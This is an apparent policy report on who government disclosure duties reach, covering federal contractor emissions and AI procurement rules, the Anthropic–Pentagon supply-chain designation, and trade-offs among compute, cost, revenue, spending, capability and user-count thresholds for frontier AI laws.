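The agencies estimated that 4,413 suppliers would fall in the lower tier and 1,353 in the upper tier. These suppliers were a small fraction of the companies registered to sell to the government, but they accounted for roughly 86% of the emissions attributed to federal purchasing. Each supplier's emissions total would have covered its whole business, including work for private customers.

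A company with $52 million in contracts could have escaped the upper tier by turning down $2 million of work. Dividing its contracts into smaller ones would not have helped, but it could have let another company sign some of them and done the work as a subcontractor, because the proposal did not apply to subcontractors. The larger suppliers would still have had to ask their own suppliers about emissions to complete their reports.

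Many objections concerned the upper tier, where suppliers would have had to file through CDP, a non-profit that runs a disclosure questionnaire, and get their targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, another private body. Critics complained that unelected organisations would decide who could sell to the government, and could change their standards without the government's consent. Contractors said they could not reliably measure the emissions of companies they did not control.

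Opponents also doubted that the President had the authority to impose the rule. The federal procurement statute allows the President to set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. In August 2022 an appeals court had found that this power probably did not extend to requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A duty that covered a supplier's private business was open to a similar challenge.

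In December 2023 Congress barred the Defense Department from requiring emissions inventories from "nontraditional" contractors, which do little or no work under its full cost-accounting rules. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA withdrew their proposed rule requiring federal contractors to disclose emissions. The rule never took effect, so nobody knows how many suppliers would have stopped selling to the government, or sold less to it, because of the rule.

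### When suppliers leave

A firm just above a revenue threshold can often escape by giving up a little business. A supplier that wants to escape a clause with no value threshold has to give up all its government work. If it sells G to the government each year at a profit margin of m, and the clause costs it F a year, it will stay as long as

mG > F.

A supplier with a 10% margin and a compliance cost of $1 million would be better off if it stopped selling to the government when those sales are below $10 million. The formula leaves out future sales and any prestige from having a government customer.

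The calculation is different for a duty that covers the supplier's whole business. If compliance costs a fraction c of total revenue, and the government accounts for a share s of that revenue, the supplier stays only if

s > c/m.

Suppose compliance costs 0.1% of total revenue and the margin is again 10%. Any supplier that gets less than 1% of its revenue from the government would then leave. A company with $50 billion in revenue and $300 million in government sales would pay $50 million to protect a profit of $30 million. A specialist that gets most of its revenue from government contracts would stay, even if compliance cost it a much larger share of revenue. Duties that cover a supplier's whole business therefore risk driving away the large commercial companies for which that coverage matters most.

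There is some evidence that companies leave defence contracting, but little of it isolates the effect of a single rule. For *Military Acquisitions* (2017), the Government Accountability Office interviewed 12 companies that generally chose not to compete for defence contracts. They cited slow and complicated purchasing, unstable budgets, government-specific terms and fears about losing intellectual property. One said it had used 25 full-time staff for a year to prepare a defence proposal, while a commercial one took three part-time staff two months. Such interviews show what companies object to, but cannot show how many would return if one rule were removed.

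The Defense Department often requires suppliers to submit certified cost data when it cannot rely on competition to set a fair price. In an often-repeated story from the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US Air Force urgently wanted 6,000 commercial radios from Motorola, but the division that made them had no accounting system that could prove the government was getting the lowest price. Japan's government reportedly bought the radios and donated them. If the story is right, the US government got the radios through an intermediary and never received the cost data.

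The cybersecurity certification that the Defense Department began writing into contracts in November 2025 may eventually provide better evidence. The department estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, not counting the security measures themselves. A supplier with a 10% margin would need about $350,000 a year in defence sales to cover the assessment, so suppliers that get only occasional small orders have the most reason to leave.

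A simple count of departures would probably overstate the certification's effect. The Government Accountability Office found in *Small Business Contracting* (2021) that the number of small businesses with Defense Department contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, before the certification rule, although the value of their contracts rose by about 15%. A better test would compare suppliers that handle sensitive defence information, and so need the assessment, with similar suppliers that do not.

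The Pentagon plans to extend its disclosure requirements on foreign ownership to 38,000 contractors and may do so soon. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports complaints that the exemption for commercial contractors is unclear. Such an exemption keeps ordinary companies selling to the military, but only if they can tell that it applies to them.

### What federal buyers ask of AI vendors

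Federal AI purchasing rules come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for agencies, and from GSA. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, mostly governs the agencies that buy AI. According to the OECD's summary of the memorandum (2026), it tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, track how well AI performs and manage its risks. It also encourages agencies to ask for new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product the agency already uses.

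A second memorandum, OMB's M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), contains a real disclosure duty. It carries out an executive order by President Trump against what the order calls "woke AI". The order requires large language models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memorandum applies to any large language model an agency buys, whatever the price, so splitting a contract into smaller ones does not avoid the duty.

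Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card summarising matters such as training, risks and test scores; user guides; and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Developers of well-known models usually publish most of this already, so the minimum duty adds little to their costs.

An agency can ask for much more if it thinks its planned use requires it. The longer list includes:

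- system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question
- the kinds of output that safety filters block
- the methods and results of tests for bias
- any training or development done abroad, and in which country
- any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government.

Read literally, the last item includes changes made for California or New York as well as for the European Union. A developer might mind disclosing its system prompts and filters more than anything on the minimum list, since a competitor could learn from them. But under the memorandum, agencies should avoid requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable, and no one has to publish what vendors disclose. An agency could therefore receive detailed information about a model that the public and state regulators never see.

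OMB tells agencies to treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to fix a problem. OMB exempts national security systems from the memorandum but encourages agencies to apply it to them too. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy passed the memorandum on to its contracting officers in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05*, dated 8 May 2026.

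GSA's contract clause is newer and aims mainly to protect government data. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model substantially more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or makes it perform worse. The government can test the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend its use at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that a contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

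The notice of weakened guardrails is the contractor duty closest to the state laws on frontier AI, but neither M-26-04 nor the GSA clause requires anything like SB 53's framework on catastrophic risk. A vendor could answer every question about political bias without disclosing whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

### Resellers and the developers behind them

Agencies often buy AI from a reseller, or as one feature of a larger software product. M-26-04 still applies, but the reseller may not have the information it requires. OMB acknowledges that what the agency can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. In *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild therefore advises contractors to write the same documentation duties into their own contracts with developers. A large integrator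 may be able to insist on those terms, but a small reseller of a popular model probably cannot.

Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that GSA's June 2026 draft would have imposed obligations on the whole supply chain, including developers with no part in the prime contract. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, objected that obligations "should follow the data, not the model’s authorship". The final clause largely adopts that view and requires contractors to pass the obligations on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

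| Situation | OMB's M-26-04 | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sells its model directly to an agency | Covered | Covered if the model handles government data |
| Reseller or integrator sells the model | Covered | Covered on the same condition |
| Developer supplies the reseller | Reached only if it cooperates or has agreed to by contract | Reached if it handles government data |
| Agency uses a model under a free, open-source licence | Agencies need not apply the requirements | Rules on foreign control need not flow down to fully open models |
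| Contractor uses AI only inside its own business | Not covered if the use is incidental | Not normally covered |

Whether the GSA clause reaches a developer can depend on where the model runs. If a developer hosts its model and government prompts pass through its servers, it handles government data. If an integrator runs a copy of the same model on its own machines, the developer may never see the data, in which case the clause need not flow down to it. The integrator remains responsible and must use its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, but it can report only the information it has.

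A developer could choose the second arrangement to avoid the clause, but many would choose it anyway because agencies often want to keep sensitive data off outside servers. An investigator therefore could not infer a motive from the arrangement alone.

### Developers that objected or refused

The disclosure terms have drawn complaints. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports a warning from the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, that parts of the final GSA clause could still make it harder for technology companies to take part in the public sector market. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. These are predictions from companies that wanted better terms, and neither is evidence that a vendor has left. The best-documented refusal was over something other than disclosure.

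Complaints led GSA to change its terms. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose. The June version dropped that licence and protected trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A buyer that needs a product has to bargain over its rules, so suppliers can weaken a duty without having to avoid it.

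Anthropic refused a similar demand from the Pentagon. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The following week, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

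Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation in August and blocked two wider measures, a government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the Washington case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one.

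The dispute was about how the military could use a model, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic or anyone else would refuse to disclose information. It does show that a developer that turns down a contract term can lose more than the contract. In the formula above, a supplier that leaves loses only mG. If its other customers also sell to the government and have to stop using its products, it loses some private sales too. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, even without the order that the San Francisco judge blocked. A contractor may find dropping them simpler than proving that it keeps Claude out of its defence work.

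Such a threat would make a contract-based duty much harder to escape. It would also let officials punish a company for its views, which the San Francisco judge found they had done.

### How much of a developer's business a contract can reach

A contract clause can apply to a developer's whole business, not just the product the government buys. The climate proposal would have worked this way. In 2026 the government began adding a clause to contracts that enforces an executive order against racially discriminatory diversity programmes, and GSA warns that contractors that break it may be debarred from federal contracts. An agency could in principle require any company that sells it AI to publish a safety framework covering all the company's frontier models, including those used only internally.

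Unless Congress had authorised such a clause, its defenders would have to connect it to economical purchasing, as the vaccine case showed. The Supreme Court also held in 2013 that the government could not require organisations that took its money for one programme to adopt its views in everything they did. That case concerned a pledge by charities fighting AIDS. A factual disclosure would be easier to defend, but a developer could still argue that the government was using a small purchase to control the developer's speech elsewhere.

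The present AI rules require disclosures about the product sold to the government, so an agency learns about the rest of the developer's business only where it overlaps with that product. Suppose a developer sells the same model to banks and to agencies, with different system prompts and filters. A card that describes the model's original training applies to both versions, while the answers on prompts and filters may describe only the government's. The agency learns nothing about this year's model if the government version runs on last year's, and nothing about models the developer has never sold.

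A developer that keeps a separate version for government must maintain and test two versions and explain to officials why theirs is older. That is hardly worth the work to avoid a light duty such as M-26-04's minimum list. But developers have other reasons to build government versions, including secure hosting and special terms of use, and once such a version exists, confining the disclosures to it takes almost no extra work.

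A company-wide framework would not necessarily drive developers away from government contracts. Most estimates of the cost of complying with comparable AI rules were below $1.5 million a year, which a developer could cover with $15 million in government sales at a 10% margin. Developers that sold the government a year's access for $1 evidently valued its business for more than the immediate profit.

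## Choosing the trigger and the threshold

Unlike a contract clause, which covers whoever signs the contract, a statute needs a trigger to determine whom it covers. Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report recommends starting from the purpose of the duty. A law meant to spare start-ups can use revenue or headcount, one meant to prevent misuse can use the results of capability tests, and one meant to limit disruption can use the number of people who rely on a model. Frontier AI laws have several of these aims at once, which is one reason people disagree about the trigger.

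The table compares six candidate triggers on four tests. A good trigger rises and falls with the risk, and a developer can measure it before its model does any harm. With a good trigger, getting below the threshold is expensive for the developer, or at least makes the model less dangerous. A good trigger also keeps identifying the right developers for several years without a new law.

| Trigger | Fit with risk | Measurement before harm | Cost of getting below the line | Stability over time |
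|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rough guide to capability | Possible before training starts | Usually a weaker model | Poor, as runs grow and methods improve |
| Training cost | Much like compute | Possible, but people disagree on what to count | Low where several companies share the work | Better than compute, because computing gets cheaper |
| Revenue | Weak, though it tracks use and ability to pay | Often too late for a new developer | Low just above the line, high far above it | Fairly good |
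| Research spending | Moderate | Possible from budgets | Low where AI shares staff and chips with other work | Fairly good, unless dangerous models become cheap |
| Measured capability | Best | Only during or after training | Low if the developer runs its own tests | Good, if the tests keep up |
| Number of users | Good for widespread failures, poor for weapons | Only after release | Low if the developer does the counting | Fair |

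Bommasani and colleagues add that outsiders should be able to check the number. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let each company decide whether it was covered, which led to little compliance.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available way to pick out models for a closer look. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts unseen data, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without revealing how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small developers.

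Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it in training to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

Supporters of compute thresholds want compute to decide only which developers must notify the regulator and test their models, and they don't claim that it measures risk well. The test results would then help decide which safeguards a model needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives the practical case for this approach. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and most models plainly don't need them. If developers released 1,000 models a year and each test cost $200,000, testing every model would cost $200 million, while testing only the 25 largest would cost $5 million.

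Cohere, which develops language models, disputes the reasoning from compute to capability and from capability to risk in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Cleaner data, fine-tuning and new designs can make a model more capable without extra training compute. The harm a capable model does depends on its training data, its safeguards and where people use it. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, which cannot distinguish a refrigerator from a dangling live wire. It also expects developers to keep their compute just under the threshold and make up the difference with better methods. President Biden's executive order had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models that used biological sequence data, and Cohere thought a developer might limit that data to stay out of the stricter category.

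Cohere points out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on ten times as much data, uses about the same compute. The prediction that developers will game the threshold also needs a qualification. A developer that learns to get the same results from half the compute would normally use the full amount and have a better model. Staying below the threshold still means giving up that better model, but a model below the threshold may now be as dangerous as the ones the legislature had in mind.

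*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises a more serious problem, which is that a training threshold ignores the compute a model uses after release. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before it answers, and it does better the longer it works on a question. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A training threshold could also miss a system in which dozens of small models work together, because each one may fall below the threshold.

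Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model. Reinforcement learning is easier to add, and the state laws already count it when the developer does it. Nobody knows before release how much compute customers will use to run a model, so counting that compute would give up the early measurement that makes compute an attractive trigger. Legislators would also have to say exactly which operations count, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this will get harder as training methods change.

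Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding whom to ask for information and tests, but models below the threshold may still be unsafe.

### Training cost

SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, the cost threshold corresponds to more operations without an amendment to the law. If the price of an operation halves, for example, $100 million buys twice as many.

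It is hard to decide what a model cost, and Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that it is often impossible. They wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. One company may do the initial training and another the fine-tuning, and they estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost of development comes before the final run. Their example is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on written reasoning from one of its own models. They put the cost of the final run at under $1,000, and the cost of all the research behind it, at both companies, at close to $1 billion. The model would fall below a $100 million threshold if the law counted only the final run, but above it if the law counted all the research.

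A law can specify which costs count, as the original RAISE Act did by referring to compute costs. But a narrower definition makes it easier for a developer to build on someone else's expensive model and report only its own small share of the cost.

### Revenue

Appenzeller and Perault would use revenue instead. A company with high revenue has built a model and sold it successfully, so it can afford lawyers and auditors. A start-up may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training to compete with larger companies, so they think training spending is a poor measure of whether a company can afford to comply.

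They also want a high threshold. They criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold because it would cover many start-ups, and are more comfortable with a Texas proposal set at $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were both far below $100 billion at the time, so a disclosure law with that threshold would not have covered two of the leading developers.

Chilson's *More on SB 53* (2025), written shortly before the bill passed, objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Chilson's complaint is that the exemption contradicts the bill's own reasoning. Chilson is not asking for the bill to cover more developers, since Chilson considers the risks small and the law not worth its cost for companies of any size.

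The best defense of a revenue threshold is that it is meant to measure which developers can pay to comply, and roughly how many people use their products, rather than how dangerous those products are. That justifies giving small developers shorter forms, more time or help with the cost. It is a weaker justification for SB 53's exemption for a developer with $490 million in revenue, which could easily afford to publish how it tests for catastrophic risk.

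Revenue also comes well after training. Suppose a new laboratory trains a model in 2026, releases it in 2027 and earns $700 million that year. Under the state laws, the laboratory enters the upper tier in 2028, two years after the training run.

Company-wide revenue can also identify the wrong businesses. Chilson cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. SB 53 covers such a company only if it trains a frontier model, so it can stay out by licensing one and customising it. The original developer usually still has the upper-tier duties, but if a bank with $20 billion in revenue licenses its model from a laboratory with $300 million in revenue, neither company has them.

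Bommasani and colleagues also warn against using ordinary measures of company size. Some leading AI developers have few employees, while a very large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies that work at the frontier, regardless of the properties of their individual models. Their sample text sets an illustrative threshold, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems.

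Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks come from the company rather than from any single model. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the systems that watch for dangerous behaviour. American law regulates many banks as institutions because one bad decision can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They think AI developers are more like banks. They also expect the list of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the list of powerful models, so legislators would not have to revise the trigger as often.

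Part of this argument is about what the law should require once it applies. A statute can use compute as the trigger and still regulate the whole company. SB 53 does this by requiring large developers to explain how they manage risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that design as a possible intermediate step.

A spending trigger has two advantages over a revenue trigger. It covers a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell, and because planned spending counts, the duty can begin before the developer finishes a dangerous model.

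Manipulation is harder to judge. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a developer that spreads its spending over several companies. They trust existing legal doctrines to deal with that, and think any such scheme would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. Shifting costs within one company's accounts might be less obvious. Suppose a company spends $1.1 billion on advanced AI and uses the same data centres for its advertising business. Without changing its research, it could assign $150 million of the chips' cost to advertising and report $950 million in AI spending. An auditor might struggle to prove the split wrong.

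The trigger would also miss a dangerous model built cheaply. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that a small company can produce an influential and potentially risky model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that the biggest spenders would still pose special risks and need their own rules even if cheap, dangerous models were common, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

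### Measured capability and number of users

A capability trigger would apply when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It fits the risk better than any of the financial measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a thorough test costs $0.5 million and has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous capability, which would bring $5 million in compliance costs. The expected cost of looking is

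$0.5 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $1.5 million,

and the cost of not looking is zero. The public depends heavily on the developers' own research for what it knows about these risks, so it could end up knowing less than it did before the law.

The problem mostly goes away if something other than capability triggers the duty to test. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer above the compute threshold has to test its model whatever it expects to find, so skipping the test would break the law. The developer could still test half-heartedly, for example by giving the model too few attempts or no access to useful software. To catch this, an outside evaluator or a government laboratory would have to repeat some of the tests.

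Timing is harder to fix, because a dangerous ability may first appear during training, when it is hardest to measure. Bommasani and colleagues call capability thresholds promising but say that people must first agree on which tests to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider extra duties for any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability, as long as the legislature drafts that trigger cautiously.

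The number of users is a better guide to how much disruption a faulty model can cause. If hundreds of millions of people rely on one model, a fault can affect many businesses at once, even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, it can already consider the model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

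But a model has no users until somebody deploys it, and a developer may use its most powerful model only internally. If anyone can download a model, its developer may not know how many people run it. Telegram's dispute with the Commission shows how long a company and a regulator can argue over whom to count. Heim and Koessler would add user numbers to a compute threshold to catch the most widely used models, but would not make user numbers the first filter.

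### Requiring both tests or either

Legislators can combine two triggers so that a developer must meet both, or so that either is enough. The table applies SB 53's thresholds to four hypothetical developers.

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest model above 10^26 operations** | Laboratory with $40 million in sales and $2 billion in yearly research spending. "Both": not covered. "Either": covered | AI company with $8 billion in sales. "Both": covered. "Either": covered |
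| **Largest model at or below 10^26 operations** | University spin-off with $5 million in sales. "Both": not covered. "Either": not covered | Retailer with $20 billion in sales and a small model for ordering stock. "Both": not covered. "Either": covered |

A rule that requires a developer to meet both criteria covers only the AI company. A rule that requires either one also covers the laboratory, whose model may be just as dangerous, and the retailer, whose model is almost certainly less so.

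The choice also changes how a developer can get out. Suppose it costs a developer A to stay below the compute line and R to stay below the revenue line, while compliance costs F. If it is heading over both lines, it will avoid a "both" rule when the cheaper way out costs less than compliance:

min(A, R) < F.

To avoid an "either" rule it has to stay below both lines, so it will do so only if

A + R < F.

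If A is $30 million, R is $2 million and F is $5 million, the developer would avoid a "both" rule by spending $2 million to hold down its revenue. Avoiding an "either" rule would cost $32 million, so it would comply. A developer over only one threshold could avoid an "either" rule by paying to get under that one. In the three states, once training has started, a developer can leave the upper tier only by holding down its revenue.

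A rule that covers companies meeting either of two triggers makes the regulated tier harder to avoid, but it works badly when one trigger has nothing to do with AI. If company-wide revenue alone were enough, a disclosure duty could reach thousands of banks, hospitals and shops that have no frontier model to disclose anything about. Both triggers should therefore measure AI activity.

Anthropic's June framework, as the Chinese press described it, mixes the two approaches by combining a compute test with a second test that a developer can meet through either AI revenue or research spending. It would cover the laboratory in the table because of its spending, but not the retailer. Under SB 53, the laboratory would have only the lighter duties. It would also fall outside the middle tier of the federal FRONTIER Act because its sales are below $50 million. Of these three designs, the June framework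 is the hardest to avoid for a developer that spends heavily and sells little.

A legislature can also let a regulator add developers that the formula misses. Some versions of SB 1047 tried to cover such cases in the statute itself, by including models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but argues that a fast-moving industry sometimes needs one. In the EU, the Commission can add models, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to them. Such a power gives developers less certainty, but one that stops just short of the threshold also can't be sure of avoiding the duties.

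### How many models will pass the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that most supporters of SB 1047 chose the threshold of 10^26 operations to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. No scientific finding shows that models become dangerous at that level. As developers train larger models, any fixed compute threshold will cover more than the generation it was chosen to catch.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly this will happen. They started with the total compute available for AI and assumed it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. That rate is a weighted average of one forecast of 3.4 and a historical trend of 6.3, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assumed developers would use 40% of the compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute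 among models of different sizes. In the 2023 data, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute.

The calculation was run 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of released models above each line by the end of the year and the range that contained 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
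|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The yearly increase gets larger each time. At 10^25 operations, the median forecast adds 32 models in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell inside their ranges every time. But they had built the model with data from the same years, which weakens this as evidence. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had counted 24. This test was not fully independent either, because they had given the model the size of that year's largest training run.

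Evidence from 2026 is indirect. In April 2025 Epoch counted about 30 models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. A year later Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, which roughly fits the forecast. By late November 2026 commentators put the leading models at around 10^27, which also fits. Crowell & Moring's figures for models above 10^26, a handful in 2026 and about 30 by 2027, are closer to the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range than to the median. Outside estimates of compute are so rough that the true number could be well above or below either forecast.

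The forecasts also count models rather than developers with legal duties. Some models will never reach the European or American market, a few companies will train many of the rest, and a revenue test reduces the number of developers further. However, Epoch's database includes only notable models, so the forecast may miss some. A company that modifies someone else's model may also have its own duties.

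### When a fixed number drifts

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary developers cross a threshold that the legislature meant for the leaders. Better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and better methods cut that requirement to a third each year. The next table shows the effect.

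| Years from now | Operations needed | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

Raising the threshold helps with the first problem and makes the second worse. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving it either way. A regulator should raise it if tests show that the models just above it pose little risk, or if it now covers many developers that can't afford to comply. Improving methods are a reason to lower it. Society's defences also matter because better protection against cyberattacks or epidemics makes a given capability less dangerous.

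Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run. For example, a regulator could identify the largest model trained every three months and cover every new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest model used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If someone then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 at the next update.

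A threshold set relative to the largest model keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady. The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest in each year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35. A tighter threshold, within a factor of about three, would cover six to eight new models a year.

A moving threshold also has drawbacks. Someone has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations could be inside the tier in March and outside it in June because a rival trained a bigger model, or it could wait for that to happen. Its own model would be no less dangerous. A moving threshold therefore suits duties that concern the newest and least understood models, such as notice of a new training run, but not duties that guard against a particular danger. Legislators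 could use a moving threshold for the heavier tier and keep a fixed one for incident reports and basic disclosures.

Cohere proposes a different moving threshold, which would cover the models that score highest on regularly updated tests of capability, safety or risk, perhaps with separate thresholds for language, code and biology. That would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But the scores are available only after training, and a developer that ran its own tests would have a reason to aim for a mediocre result.

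### The dispute over 10^25

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American states' figure and is the most out of date. Bertuzzi describes it as based on 2023 technology and reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so.

The case for a higher threshold rests largely on the shortage of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began on 2 August. If Kumar and Manning's median is right, there will be 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, or more than two for each member of the unit. Some of those models will fall outside the Act, but others may create extra work because someone has to read each provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk.

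Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of models forecast to exceed it by the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But the forecast puts 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so a tenfold increase would solve the staffing problem for only about two years. The Commission would then have to raise the threshold again, hire more people, or reduce the duties for less risky models. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could combine lighter duties for those models with more staff.

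In the United States, the argument is about Anthropic's draft bill. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the bill's compute threshold on 17 October 2026, the day after Politico published the draft. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He was willing to consider some of the bill's ideas if they applied only to true frontier companies.

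Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs was about 100 times below the compute of the leading models. He added that smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for more advanced systems, and that well-funded laboratories could bear the cost more easily.

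The fixed-cost argument supports Sacks up to a point. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that complying with draft EU rules would add 0.07% to the cost of building a model with 10^26 operations. If building costs fall in proportion to compute, the same estimates imply roughly 0.5% at 10^25, which is about seven times as large but still small. Computing has become cheaper since then, which would raise the share, and Anthropic's draft has different requirements from the EU rules.

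A second test, based on company size, would matter more to small companies than the compute threshold. If the draft keeps the revenue and spending conditions of Anthropic's June framework, a start-up with $20 million in sales and a modest research budget would stay outside the regulated tier even if it trained a model with 10^25 operations. Sacks's warning would then apply only to companies that had grown very large, but without such a condition his objection is strong.

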